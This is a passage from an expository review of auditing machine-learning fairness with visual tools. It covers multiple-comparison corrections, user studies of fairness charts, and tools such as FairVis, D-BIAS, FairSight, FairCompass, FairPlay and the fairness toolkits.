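A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for, on average, 5% of the groups that have no real difference. Four columns of the Adult data define about 1,000 possible subgroups, so even if the model treated them all alike, the tests would flag about 50 on average. Overlap between subgroups doesn't change that average, but it makes false alarms cluster. For instance, a chance result for wives is likely to show up for married women too.

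Cabrera and colleagues designed FairVis to rank its suggested subgroups by their worst results, which makes chance findings more prominent. If the true accuracy for a group of 44 is 85%, the probability of 31 or fewer correct predictions is about 1%. An analyst who had decided in advance to check married daughters could treat that result as fairly good evidence that the true accuracy for them is below 85%. But if 100 separate groups of this size all had a true accuracy of 85%, there would be a 65% chance of at least one doing as badly, so it is not surprising to find such a group at the bottom of a sorted list.

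The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a subgroup's result is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) is below 0.05 / 1,000, or 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but it makes real problems much harder to detect. The result for the 44 women would be significant only if the network were right for 26 or fewer of them (59%).

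Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, so that if the limit is 5% and a search flags 100 subgroups, about five or fewer should be false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. It compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k / (number of tests).
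3. It finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and flags that result and all those before it.

With 1,000 tests, the 1% result for the 44 women would count as significant only if more than 200 subgroups had p-values that low. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* favours this kind of control and considers Bonferroni-style methods too pessimistic for interactive tools. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) notes that one response to concerns about repeated comparisons might be to look only for very large patterns. In a fairness audit, that would mean ignoring moderate gaps in small groups.

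Both corrections need a count of the tests, which an analyst using charts rarely has. Someone who scans a strip plot of 60 subgroups, opens 20 histograms and reports one gap has made many comparisons without recording them. The charts that looked uninteresting count too, because the analyst would have reported them if they had shown a gap. *VizRec* (2018) points out that standard corrections also require the tests to be chosen independently of the data, whereas an exploring analyst decides what to check next after seeing the last chart.

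### How often people report false patterns

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (2018), Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues measured how often people mistake noise for a finding. They generated artificial data about shoppers or sleep habits, so they knew which patterns were real. Zgraggen's thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), describes the experiment in full.

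The participants were 28 university students who had taken at least an introductory statistics course. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records with an interactive charting tool and write down "any reliable observations". Each participant then watched a recording of the session, overlaid with their eye movements, alongside an experimenter and explained what they had been comparing. Participants had written down 155 observations, and these reviews revealed another 620 comparisons that they had made but not reported.

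More than 60% of the observations were wrong. The researchers then turned each observation into a statistical test to see how many of the false ones different kinds of checking would remove.

| Check | Average share of positive claims that were false |
|---|---|
| Participant's own judgement | 74% |
| Tests on the same data, correcting only for reported observations | 11% |
| Tests on new data, or on the same data with all comparisons counted | About 5% |

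The second row is the most relevant to an audit. Those tests used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%, but the actual rate was about twice that because the correction left out the unreported comparisons.

The 74% is less likely to apply elsewhere because it depends on how rare real patterns were. The shopping data had 12 attributes, and the researchers had built a relationship into only six of the 66 possible pairs. Sex, marital status, working hours and income are all linked in the Adult data, so a smaller share of the apparent patterns there would be false.

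Statistical tests can also fail to detect a real pattern. One participant noticed that slightly more than half of the women slept longer than the men, but none of the tests confirmed it. This was the only one of the 155 observations on which a participant did better than every test.

### Drawing the uncertainty

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that the students had no reason to be cautious and that the students' charts did not show uncertainty. Their own experiment added both. They showed 180 online participants 12, 16 or 20 charts at a time, each with data from 20 of a region's 200 shops, and asked which regions were profitable on average. Participants gained 50 points for each region they correctly called profitable and lost 150 for each one they wrongly called profitable, a ratio intended to keep false discoveries below 25%.

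One group of participants saw only a dot for each shop, and the others saw either the average with a 50% confidence interval or a curve showing how plausible each average was. False discoveries made up 39% of the "profitable" answers with intervals and 34% with curves. Testing every chart separately without a correction would have produced about 45%, and participants who saw only dots had an even higher rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure kept the rate below 20%.

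The displays therefore helped, but they didn't replace a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants made false positives at about the same rate whether they saw 12 charts or 20, and only two of the 180 described taking the number of charts into account from the start. The displays lowered the rate of false discoveries, but participants also missed more of the regions that were truly profitable.

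Few fairness tools show this kind of uncertainty. FairVis uses the same kind of line in its strips for a subgroup of 44 people as for one of 20,000, and the What-If Tool shows its error rates without intervals. Friendly's version of the four-fold display has confidence rings, and Vengroff's impact charts show estimates from 50 models. Slice Finder and FairTree run significance tests.

Fairlearn offers bootstrap intervals for its fairness measures. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing records, with repetition, and recalculates the measure each time. Ferrara and colleagues show that this method fails for the smallest groups. The two girls have the same prediction, so every new sample of them does too. The resulting interval, −20.4 to −19.2 points, is just as misleading as the one from the large-sample formula.

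Zgraggen also built a prototype designed to keep count of an analyst's comparisons. Whenever the analyst filters a chart, the prototype tests the filtered group against the whole dataset and adds the result to a list. A gauge shows how much of the allowance for false discoveries remains, and small squares show roughly how much more data a result would need to become significant. It is hard to work out what the analyst was comparing, because the same two charts could prompt a comparison of averages, spreads or shapes. A simple classifier given transcripts of participants' remarks identified the right kind of comparison 68% of the time.

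### Shrinking estimates for small groups

Shrinkage changes the estimate itself. It pulls each group's result towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small:

adjusted accuracy = (number correct + m × overall accuracy) / (number of people + m)

The analyst chooses m or estimates it from how much the groups vary. With m set to 50 and an overall accuracy of 85%, the figure for the 44 women rises from 70.5% to 78%, while the figure for 4,400 people rises only to 70.6%. A sorted list of adjusted figures is less likely to have tiny groups at both ends. *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization* (2018) proposes regularisation, the family of methods that includes shrinkage, as an alternative to correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper says that nobody had yet applied regularisation to exploratory visual analysis.

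In a fairness audit, shrinkage has the drawback of assuming that a small group resembles everyone else until the data show otherwise. If the model's true accuracy for married daughters is 70%, the adjusted figure overstates it. An analyst should show the raw figure and the group's size alongside the adjusted figure.

Ferrara and colleagues tested a related approach that uses the incomes in the training data as a starting point for each group's selection rate. For the 12 older men, one version narrowed the Bayesian interval from [−17.6, 17.6] points to [−19.6, 5.2]. The extra precision comes from assuming that the model's selection rates resemble the shares of high earners in the data, an assumption an auditor may want to test.

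### Confirming a subgroup on new data

*VizRec* describes testing on an independent sample as the simplest and safest remedy. For the Adult data, an analyst could divide the records into three parts and proceed as follows:

1. Train the model on the first part.
2. Search the second part freely, with any charts or algorithms.
3. Write down the definition of each suspect subgroup, the measure and the expected direction of the gap.
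4. Test only those subgroups on the third part, correcting for the number on the list.

If the list has ten subgroups, the Bonferroni limit is 0.005 instead of 0.00005, however many charts the analyst looked at during the search. The drawback is a smaller sample. If the third part had only 22 married daughters and the model was right for 15 of them, the interval for its accuracy would be 47% to 84%. The third part is also no longer independent once the analyst has seen the results and gone back to search for more subgroups.

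Using a larger dataset helps more than finding a better way to divide the data into groups. A group that accounts for 44 of the Adult table's 48,842 rows would have about 1,500 members in ACSIncome if it made up the same share. Finding the same gap in ACSIncome would also show that it isn't peculiar to 1994, although failing to find it would not prove that the original gap was noise.

Researchers have recently begun to validate discovered subgroups in medicine. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They clustered 22,281 test images into 15 subgroups of 223 to 4,354 images and calculated 95% intervals for each. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the other images in 11 subgroups, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference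 on average at the 5% level. The true positive rate differed significantly in only seven. In one subgroup, accuracy was 89% (±4 points), but the true positive rate was 39% (±18 points).

These gaps are very unlikely to be noise, but some arise because the researchers used the model's own predictions to form the clusters. One cluster consists almost entirely of images that the model labelled positive. As expected for such a group, the model's true positive rate there is 98% and it correctly clears only 2% of healthy patients. The researchers labelled another cluster "unknown" because it matched no recorded characteristic well enough. Subgroups with explicit definitions, such as married women listed as "own child", are easier for others to look for in another dataset.

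## What people conclude from fairness charts

Even when a gap on the screen is real, the person looking at it may misread it. Studies of people reading fairness charts measure four different outcomes:

- understanding a fairness measure
- finding a planted bias, meaning one that the researchers put there
- trusting a system
- judging correctly that no bias is present

People who read a fairness chart correctly don't necessarily understand it or trust the system, and good results on any one of these don't guarantee good results on another. For example, someone can point to the lowest score on a dashboard without knowing what it measures. Trust is desirable only if the system deserves it.

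A case study written by a tool's designers tests none of the four. The data scientist in the FairVis example is imaginary, and Ghai and Mueller analyzed the Adult Income data with D-BIAS themselves. These examples show what a tool can display to someone who already knows how it works, but not what a newcomer would conclude from it.

### Learning what a measure means

Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education*, taught 413 business school students about disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' selection rates, with an example about loans. They assigned the students at random to three versions of the lesson and left 31 who were studying computer science out of the analysis. The remaining 382 had one of these versions:

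- text with pictures of confusion matrices (134 students)
- a static chart that also showed how far the measure was from its fair value (126)
- an interactive chart, in which students could change the numbers in the matrices and watch the measure move (122)

Before the lesson, the students answered only 17% of the test questions correctly. When they retook the test afterwards, scores rose about 13 percentage points more with either chart than with text, though the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 1 to 25 points. Scores on a second set of questions, which tested comprehension in more depth, were low for all three versions and did not differ significantly. The charts therefore helped students recall the material, but the experiment provides no evidence that they helped students understand it.

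The study doesn't provide much evidence about interaction either, because only 16 of the 122 students with the interactive chart changed any numbers. The other 106 effectively had a static chart. Seven of the 16 praised the interaction, but students who choose to experiment with a chart may not be typical. Yan, Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the students worked unsupervised and that the amount of text may have overwhelmed them.

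Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, point out that designers of earlier fairness tools for non-experts assumed that people understood the measures displayed. They tested this assumption with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, who used FairAware, a dashboard for a system that suggests job vacancies. FairAware shows four fairness measures for each group and combines them into an overall score, with weights that the user can adjust.

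The participants took a nine-item test of how the measures and the overall score work. The median result was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. The average improvement was statistically significant, but everyone answered the same questions twice and the study had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of it.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Their ratings of how well they understood the tool correlated more strongly with how familiar they felt with fairness measures beforehand (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). An experienced auditor's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have read a dashboard correctly.

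### Finding the group that a system treats worst

Verheyden and colleagues generated the records of 10,000 job candidates for FairAware, so they knew which groups were at a disadvantage. For example, they gave women, and candidates aged 54 or over, two fewer skills on average. Each participant chose an attribute and named the group they thought experienced the most bias.

Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and the remaining 14 were wrong or too vague. Scores on the test of understanding did not predict who succeeded. Successful participants spent longer on the task and were somewhat younger.

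Understanding probably mattered so little because of the dashboard's layout. The main page displays the three groups with the worst overall scores, and users can look up the scores for any other group. They can therefore find the worst-treated group mostly by reading labels and comparing numbers.

A later task asked which other attributes might have contributed to the bias. FairAware has a causal graph for this purpose, but only 10 of the 70 participants used it. Seven people called the graph the most helpful part of the dashboard, yet only two of them had used it for the task. This is a reason to be cautious about D-BIAS, whose users have to judge and edit such a graph.

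The way a tool presents suspected biases also affects where people look. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) asked 16 people to review models that rated the employees of fictitious companies. Each person used two prototypes. One listed only the measures on which a group differed significantly from everyone else. The other showed all the measures and highlighted the significant ones in yellow. Participants marked whatever they thought needed further investigation.

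Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software had not flagged. But when they used the list, they gave such measures less thought, although they could click on a group's name to see all its measures. The task had no right answers, so the result concerns attention rather than accuracy. It still matters for tools such as Slice Finder, which lists only subgroups with unusually high loss.

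Flagged results can mislead people too. With ten tests per group at the 5% level, the prototypes would raise about one false flag for every two groups even if a model treated everyone alike.

### Trust, perceived bias and the choice of chart

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to use the Adult data. About three-quarters of its 818 participants were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The researchers trained a model on age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex, and presented its output as loan decisions. In a test set, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

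Participants saw seven scenarios, each with a chart explaining the model's decision. One scenario compared a man and a woman who were identical in every attribute except sex but received different decisions. After each scenario, participants answered three kinds of question:

- Comprehension questions asked what the model had decided and which attributes had pushed it towards that decision.
- Questions about perceived bias included whether the model was fair and whether it used potentially discriminating factors.
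- Trust questions included how far participants would rely on the model to decide about a loan for themselves or for others.

The researchers first compared six types of explanatory chart, with a separate group of participants for each. Average comprehension was 39 points for charts that directly show the size and direction of each attribute's effect, and 23 for charts that leave readers to infer them. Across all six groups, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). Perceived bias accounted for most of this link, and lower trust was appropriate because the model was biased.

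The ceteris-paribus profile, the same kind of single-person curve that the What-If Tool draws, was one of the less comprehensible charts. People perceived the least bias and reported the most trust when they saw it, although all six charts showed the same model. An auditor who relied on such curves alone might be reassured too easily.

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three experiments, each comparing two groups of participants whose surveys differed in one respect. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. As with Slice Finder's effect sizes, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

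| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to the curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a complex display instead of a simple one for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The complex display reduced perceived bias almost as much as replacing the model did. The researchers designed one display to lower perceived bias and the other to raise it, so ordinary design choices may have smaller effects. Still, a company could make a biased model look fairer just by changing the charts.

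Self-interest may matter even more. People trusted the model much more if they expected it to give them a loan, or if they expected a refusal and thought that was correct (d = 1.26). This result is correlational, but it is far larger than any effect on trust in the table. Kaufman and colleagues also caution that seeing sex among the model's inputs may have prompted people to think about bias.

In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) measured trust by asking 1,326 people to choose between two investment models. One gave men and women equal returns, while the other had a higher average return but favoured one sex. People who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw bar charts.

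That difference did not appear again in a second experiment with 410 people, eight wordings and four bar chart designs. The fair model's share was 41.0% with text and 42.7% with bars. Together, the two experiments give no good reason to expect that text generally makes people care more about fairness. The choices don't measure understanding, since someone could notice the bias and still prefer the higher return.

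In another experiment, people were less likely to choose a model with an explicit "biased" label, even when it was the fairer of the two. A warning label in an audit tool could similarly outweigh the figures beside it.

Charts can also influence what people think of the groups themselves. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, showed crowdworkers charts of unequal social outcomes. Charts that hide the variation within each group, such as bar charts, tended to increase stereotyping, including the belief that a group's own deficiencies explain its results. Emphasising that variation, for instance by drawing a dot for every person, reduced stereotyping. An analyst could draw such a chart of incomes from ACSIncome, but not from the standard Adult table.

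### D-BIAS against an imaginary automated method

Ghai and Mueller tested D-BIAS with eight graduate students and two software engineers. Most had studied computer science but had no background in visualisation or fairness. Each participant used D-BIAS and a simpler comparison tool, in random order, on the Adult data.

The comparison tool had a button labelled "Debias & Evaluate", but clicking it ran no algorithm. After a short artificial delay, the tool displayed the best scores that D-BIAS could achieve. This made both tools appear equally effective, so the study could focus on how people felt about using them.

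Participants rated D-BIAS higher than the comparison tool for trust, accountability and interpretability, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. All five differences were statistically significant, but the study's design nearly guaranteed some of them. One accountability question was whether the credit or blame for reducing bias belonged to the system or to the participant's own input, and the comparison tool let participants contribute almost nothing. It also didn't explain how it had changed the data, so a low rating for interpretability was likely. A real automated method with a clear explanation would have been a harder test for D-BIAS.

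Participants gave D-BIAS high ratings for trust, but the ratings do not show that this trust was warranted. Users can widen the income gap with the same controls that narrow it, and the study did not test whether participants would notice a harmful change or trust the tool less after one.

All ten participants also successfully completed five tasks with checkable answers, such as identifying proxies and deciding whether the data were biased with respect to an attribute. This is some evidence that people can find a bias with D-BIAS, but the participants had just taken a tutorial and could ask a moderator for help throughout. Ghai and Mueller conclude from the completed tasks that D-BIAS is easy to use, although the participants found the comparison tool easier.

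### Comparing lay judgements with formal measures

Constantin, Dück and colleagues treated people's opinions as a standard for choosing between fairness measures in *How Do Algorithmic Fairness Metrics Align with Human Judgement?*. In their tool, FairAlign, non-experts view charts of a model's results and rate the model's fairness from −3 to 3, where 0 means completely fair and the two ends mean completely unfair to one group or the other.

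In a pilot study, six white men with little or no expertise in AI rated eight models of the Adult data for fairness by race and by sex. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each man's ranking of the models with the rankings given by six fairness measures. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Demographic parity matched the men's judgements best, with an average of 0.71 for race and 0.43 for sex. If there are no ties, a value of 0.71 means that two rankings of the eight models put 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order. The averages for the other five measures ranged from −0.30 to 0.20.

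The men may not have believed in demographic parity, even though their ratings matched it. FairAlign pairs demographic parity with a dashboard that shows only predictions, and the other five measures with a dashboard that also shows the true labels. If the researchers kept to these pairings in their analysis, the men had little information besides selection rates when their ratings matched demographic parity, so the high agreement might show only that they could read the chart.

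Constantin and colleagues say that six participants are too few to draw any conclusions, and they suggest a study with more than 200. Even a large study of this kind would measure how much people agree with the formulas, which is none of the four outcomes. People could agree with a measure without understanding it, and they could all overlook the same disparity.

### Unlabelled dots as an early signal of bias

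*Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (Tupakula and Shamsuddin, 2025) proposes using quick visual impressions to detect bias. A website shows participants red and blue dots representing two groups, without axis labels or numbers, and asks whether the groups look different. Participants think they are playing a game of "Spot the Difference". If most people see a difference, a statistical test follows. The aim is to find suspicious parts of a dataset with little effort before a proper analysis.

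They tried the website on university students and colleagues but do not say how many took part. They report that people were more likely to see a disparity when asked whether they noticed a difference than when asked whether the groups looked similar. One possible reason is that some people tend to answer "yes" to any question, which would count as "different" with one wording and "similar" with the other. Because the answers depend on the wording, it is hard to tell what they show about the data.

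To validate the judgements, Tupakula and Shamsuddin compared men's and women's salaries in four groups defined by age and experience. They also trained models on men's records and measured the errors when predicting men's and women's salaries. They report these figures:

| Group | "Mean salary" (men / women) | p-value for the difference | Prediction error (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, more experienced | 12,583.10 / 15,222.83 | 0.036 | 12,583.10 / 15,222.83 |
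| Older, less experienced | 14,565.93 / 15,318.95 | 0.329 | 14,565.93 / 15,318.95 |
| Younger, more experienced | 16,190.84 / 19,865.15 | 0.110 | 16,190.84 / 19,865.15 |
| Younger, less experienced | 13,577.32 / 14,324.95 | 0.288 | 13,577.32 / 14,324.95 |

All eight mean salaries match the prediction errors to the last digit. This can't be a coincidence, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The reported validation is unreliable until the authors correct the error.

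The results would be weak even if the p-values were right. Only one of the four comparisons is significant at the 5% level, and it fails the Bonferroni correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

Tupakula and Shamsuddin say that participants often flagged the group with the significant result, but they give no percentages for that group or the other three. Percentages for the other three would have been more informative, because they could have shown how often people see a difference where the test finds none. They also say that the increase in error between men and women was especially pronounced in the older, more experienced group, but in their figures the increase is larger among younger people with more experience (23%, compared with 21% in the older group).

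The authors describe the work as an early pilot and call for larger, controlled tests. They acknowledge that the sample was small and not diverse, that they did not fully randomise the question wording, and that impressions alone can be misleading. Their claim that the method works without sensitive labels needs qualification, because someone has to know which group each person belongs to before colouring the dots.

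### Recognising that no bias is present

Researchers have tested the four outcomes unevenly. The table separates studies that used the Adult data from those that used other examples.

| Outcome | With the Adult data | With other data |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a fairness measure | None of these studies | Yan, Zhou and colleagues; Verheyden and colleagues |
| Finding a bias | D-BIAS, with a moderator's help; DiscriLens, with the subgroups already on display | Verheyden and colleagues, with planted biases |
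| Trusting a system | D-BIAS; Kaufman and colleagues | Gaba and colleagues |
| Judging correctly that no bias is present | Kaufman and colleagues, in part | None of these studies |

The biases in the Adult studies came from the data or the model, so none of those studies tested whether people could find a bias that researchers had deliberately added. Ratings of a tool's usefulness, such as those for Visual Auditor, do not measure any of the four outcomes.

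Participants in the FairAware study could not answer "no bias", because the task required them to name the group with the most bias. Kaufman and colleagues came closer to testing whether people recognize a fair model. They showed some participants a model that satisfied demographic parity for sex and age, within a tolerance. On average, these participants perceived less bias than those who saw the original model. But the researchers report only the difference in scores, not how many participants correctly judged the fairer model to be fair.

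The correct answer is also debatable. Because demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds on the Adult data, a participant who cared about error rates could reasonably have called the fairer model unfair. Some people considered it discriminatory just because its inputs included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants, who were spread across the surveys, considered the model they saw discriminatory, whether or not it was the fairer one.

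The more often reviewers flag fair models, the less likely it is that a flagged model is biased. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models, 20 of them biased, and flag 60% of the biased ones. If they also flag 40% of the fair models, they will raise 44 alarms, 32 of them false. If they flag only 5% of the fair models, they will raise 16 alarms, four of them false. Researchers could measure how often participants flag biased and fair models by giving some of them a model without the disparity in question and allowing everyone to answer "none".

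## From inspection to audit

A fairness audit is a documented examination of whether a system treats groups acceptably, by stated measures and for a stated population. An analyst who finds a gap in the Adult Income data with a visual tool has done part of that work. An audit also needs:

- a stated population, such as everyone who applied to a particular lender last year
- measures chosen before anyone sees the results
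- the deployed model, with the threshold that the organisation actually uses
- a record of what the auditor examined, including whatever looked unremarkable
- an auditor who is free to report an unwelcome result
- a rule for what counts as failure

Demonstrations on the Adult data usually lack most of these. The people in the table had jobs in 1994, no organisation uses the models, and the developers choose the measures themselves.

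The choice of measures matters because several of them conflict when base rates differ. The invented model in the first section, which has the same error rates for women and men, could support very different reports:

| Measure | Women | Men | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | The model is fair |
| Accuracy | 86% | 81% | The model works better for women |
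| Precision | 45% | 73% | The model works worse for women |
| Selection rate | 16% | 25.5% | The model fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.63 |

A company could publish only the top row, and its figures would be correct. If it had to name its measures in advance, it couldn't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

### Measuring, diagnosing and repairing with FairSight

Ahn and Lin (2019), in *FairSight*, present a tool for choosing the best k candidates from a ranked list, such as the 45 loan applicants most likely to repay. They divide the work into four actions: understanding, measuring, identifying and mitigating bias. The first relies on charts of the data, the model and the ranking. The other three have separate methods for each stage:

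| Action | Data | Model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure bias | How far apart are the two groups' attributes? | Does the model separate similar people? | Do qualified people from both groups reach the top? |
| Identify its source | Find attributes that differ between the groups | Find attributes linked to the worst distortions | Shuffle an attribute, retrain and see what changes |
| Mitigate it | Remove attributes | Train with a fairness-aware method | Reorder the finished list |

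For the model stage, FairSight compares each pair of people before and after ranking:

distortion = |distance between their attributes − distance between their ranks|

If two people have similar attributes but very different ranks, the distortion is large. The tool checks whether distortions are greater between the groups than within them.

For the ranking, it gives each qualified person in the top k a weight of (n − rank) / n, where n is the number of candidates. The fairness score is the women's total weight divided by the men's. Suppose the top four of ten candidates are two qualified men, a qualified woman and an unqualified woman, in that order. The women's total is 0.7 and the men's is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so the score is 0.41.

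Because the score compares totals, it depends on how many qualified people each group has. In the 3,000-person D-BIAS sample, 107 women and 653 men are high earners, so a perfect ranking with k set to 760 would score about 0.16. Ahn and Lin warn that their ranking chart can make a fair result look unfair when one group is much larger, and this score can do the same.

Their own example avoids unequal group sizes by using 125 women and 125 men from the German loan records. An imaginary credit analyst starts with nine attributes and a score of 0.3. She removes sex and then marital status, which raises the score to 0.53. Removing the applicant's account status brings it to about 0.6, and switching to a fairness-aware training method raises it to 1.26. She then notices that approving 50 people instead of 45 improves fairness further, so she approves 50.

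This is a sensible way to develop a model, but it would be a poor audit. The analyst had no target for the score, and 1.26 means the women's total is now 26% higher than the men's. She also judged every version on the same 250 people and changed the number of loans after seeing its effect on fairness. However, FairSight keeps a list of all the rankings she generated, with their scores, so a reviewer could at least see the versions she rejected.

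Ahn and Lin also compared FairSight with the What-If Tool. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, used both tools in random order. On the nine questions that could be answered with either tool, participants were right 95% of the time with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool. They also rated FairSight as easier to understand and more useful. An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information, such as "a fairness score of 0.85", so the study tested whether people could find information in the tools. The questions followed FairSight's division into actions and stages, which probably gave it an advantage.

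### Choosing a measure with FairCompass

*FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) helps users choose a fairness measure. It combines FairVis's subgroup charts with the Fairness Compass, a decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki. The user answers the tree's questions about the application to reach a measure, which the tool then charts for the chosen subgroups.

Liu and colleagues evaluated FairCompass only by working through an example on the Adult data themselves. In their story, a bank wants to use an income model to set the size of home loans, and an analyst has to decide whether the model is fair. She answers three questions:

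1. Does a policy, such as affirmative action, apply? She answers no.
2. Are base rates equal? She sees that two-thirds of the records are men's and answers "no, but they should be".
3. Do any attributes explain differences in income? She answers yes, naming occupation and working hours.

The tree recommends conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates for women and men who share the explaining attributes. For occupation, the condition is

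P(Ŷ = 1 | women, occupation) = P(Ŷ = 1 | men, occupation)

with Ŷ = 1 again meaning a prediction above $50,000. In every occupation, the model predicts a high income for a smaller share of women than of men. Among managers, the gap is 34 percentage points. The analyst also finds gaps of more than 15 points among people who work 40, 45 or 50 hours a week. She concludes that the model is unfair and that the bank should not use it.

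The example shows some weaknesses in guided choice. The analyst answers the question about base rates with a fact about group sizes. Her "no" happens to be right, but a table with twice as many men could have equal base rates. The tree also leaves her to decide whether occupation is a legitimate explanation, although discrimination in promotions could be why men and women have different occupations. She then checks occupation and hours separately, so she never compares women and men who share both.

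The error rates give her conclusion some support, because the model more often predicts a low income for high-earning women managers than for high-earning male managers. But she chose managers partly because their gap was large, and she had not decided beforehand how large a gap would be unacceptable. The report also goes to her boss, who may not want to publish it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users could trust the tree too much. They found that a user can reasonably follow it to demographic parity for the COMPAS records, a measure they doubt is suitable there. A decision tree makes the reasons for choosing a measure easier to record, but someone still has to check the answers to its questions.

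### Negotiating over a dataset in FairPlay

An audit's failure rule involves a value judgement, and people affected by a system may disagree about it. In Behzad, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAY*, the proposed solution is negotiation. Their tool turns D-BIAS into a game for about five stakeholders. Each player first says which kinds of people they want to favour, such as job candidates with high grades, and divides a fixed amount of priority among them. The game then works as follows:

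1. A player picks an arrow in the causal graph and adjusts its strength by up to 100% in either direction.
2. The software generates a new dataset and shows how the outcomes compare with each player's wishes.
3. The next player takes a turn.
4. After all five have played, they vote on whether to accept the result. A single objection leads to another round.

Behzad and colleagues tested the game on 4,000 invented job candidates. The five roles were a hiring agency, an employer, a manager, a co-worker and a union representative. Staff and students from a computer science department formed three groups and played with assigned preferences. People with experience of the roles formed the fourth group and chose their own preferences. All four groups reached agreement, after 5, 2, 3 and 3 rounds.

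The datasets the players agreed on reduced a model's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.69 in one game and to 0.63 in the other three. The players did not see this drop because the game hides accuracy and the standard fairness measures to avoid overwhelming them. They might have agreed on different datasets if they had.

Participants gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5 to the statement that the activities led to a fairer system. Many cared more about principles than about the charts. Nearly three-quarters said they based their ethics on the morality of actions rather than on consequences, and these participants tended to weaken any arrow from age, gender or race, regardless of the effect on outcomes.

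Behzad and colleagues think agreement is unlikely without such a tool, but they did not test a group that only talked. They also acknowledge that real stakeholders might be less willing to compromise than volunteers. More fundamentally, none of the five roles is a job applicant, so the people the system would accept or reject had no vote.

FairPlay saves every move and has a clear rule for acceptance, unanimous agreement, which are two things an audit needs. However, the players accept a simulated dataset, so, as with D-BIAS, someone would still have to use real people's records to test a model trained on it.

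### Fairness toolkits and commercial platforms

Many practitioners work with code libraries instead of visual analytics tools. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes the two best known. AI Fairness 360, from IBM, offers more than 70 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it. IBM recommends it only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project, offers measures, methods for reducing bias and a detailed guide to choosing between them. Its developers had stopped work on its interactive dashboard by 2022.

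An analyst can apply either library to the deployed model if the organisation gives access to the model's predictions. But with 70 measures to choose from, an analyst who decides which to report after seeing the results can almost certainly find a reassuring one.

Automated modelling platforms choose and tune a model for people who may have no training in machine learning. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, compared eight such products for use in hiring. Four have graphical interfaces (Dataiku, DataRobot, H2O AutoML Studio and RapidMiner), and four are code libraries (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O AutoML). Narayanan used each one as a non-expert would and also trained models on hiring data to measure their fairness.

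Very few of the products had a dashboard with measures such as demographic parity or equalized odds for each group. Most displayed final figures without explaining what caused a disparity, and few helped users find proxies or monitor bias after deployment. Actions related to fairness were often untraceable, so an auditor would have no record of them. The code libraries were especially weak and often required users to write their own checks or add another library.

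These findings do not apply equally to all eight platforms, since Narayanan also lists DataRobot and Dataiku among those adding bias detection and audit trails. The walkthroughs show what a novice would probably miss, which is weaker evidence than watching novices at work. Still, one advantage of these platforms over research tools is that they train the model a company may later use, so their charts could describe the deployed system.

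### What practitioners do with the toolkits

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time. All had encountered fairness problems at work. Their task was to build a model that predicts which pupils at Portuguese schools need extra tutoring, then check it for fairness while thinking aloud.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether other columns might be proxies. The toolkits also changed the problems participants worked on. Of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits support it better. Most participants wrote their code by copying an example from the documentation, and only one tried to reason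 through what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute would mean.

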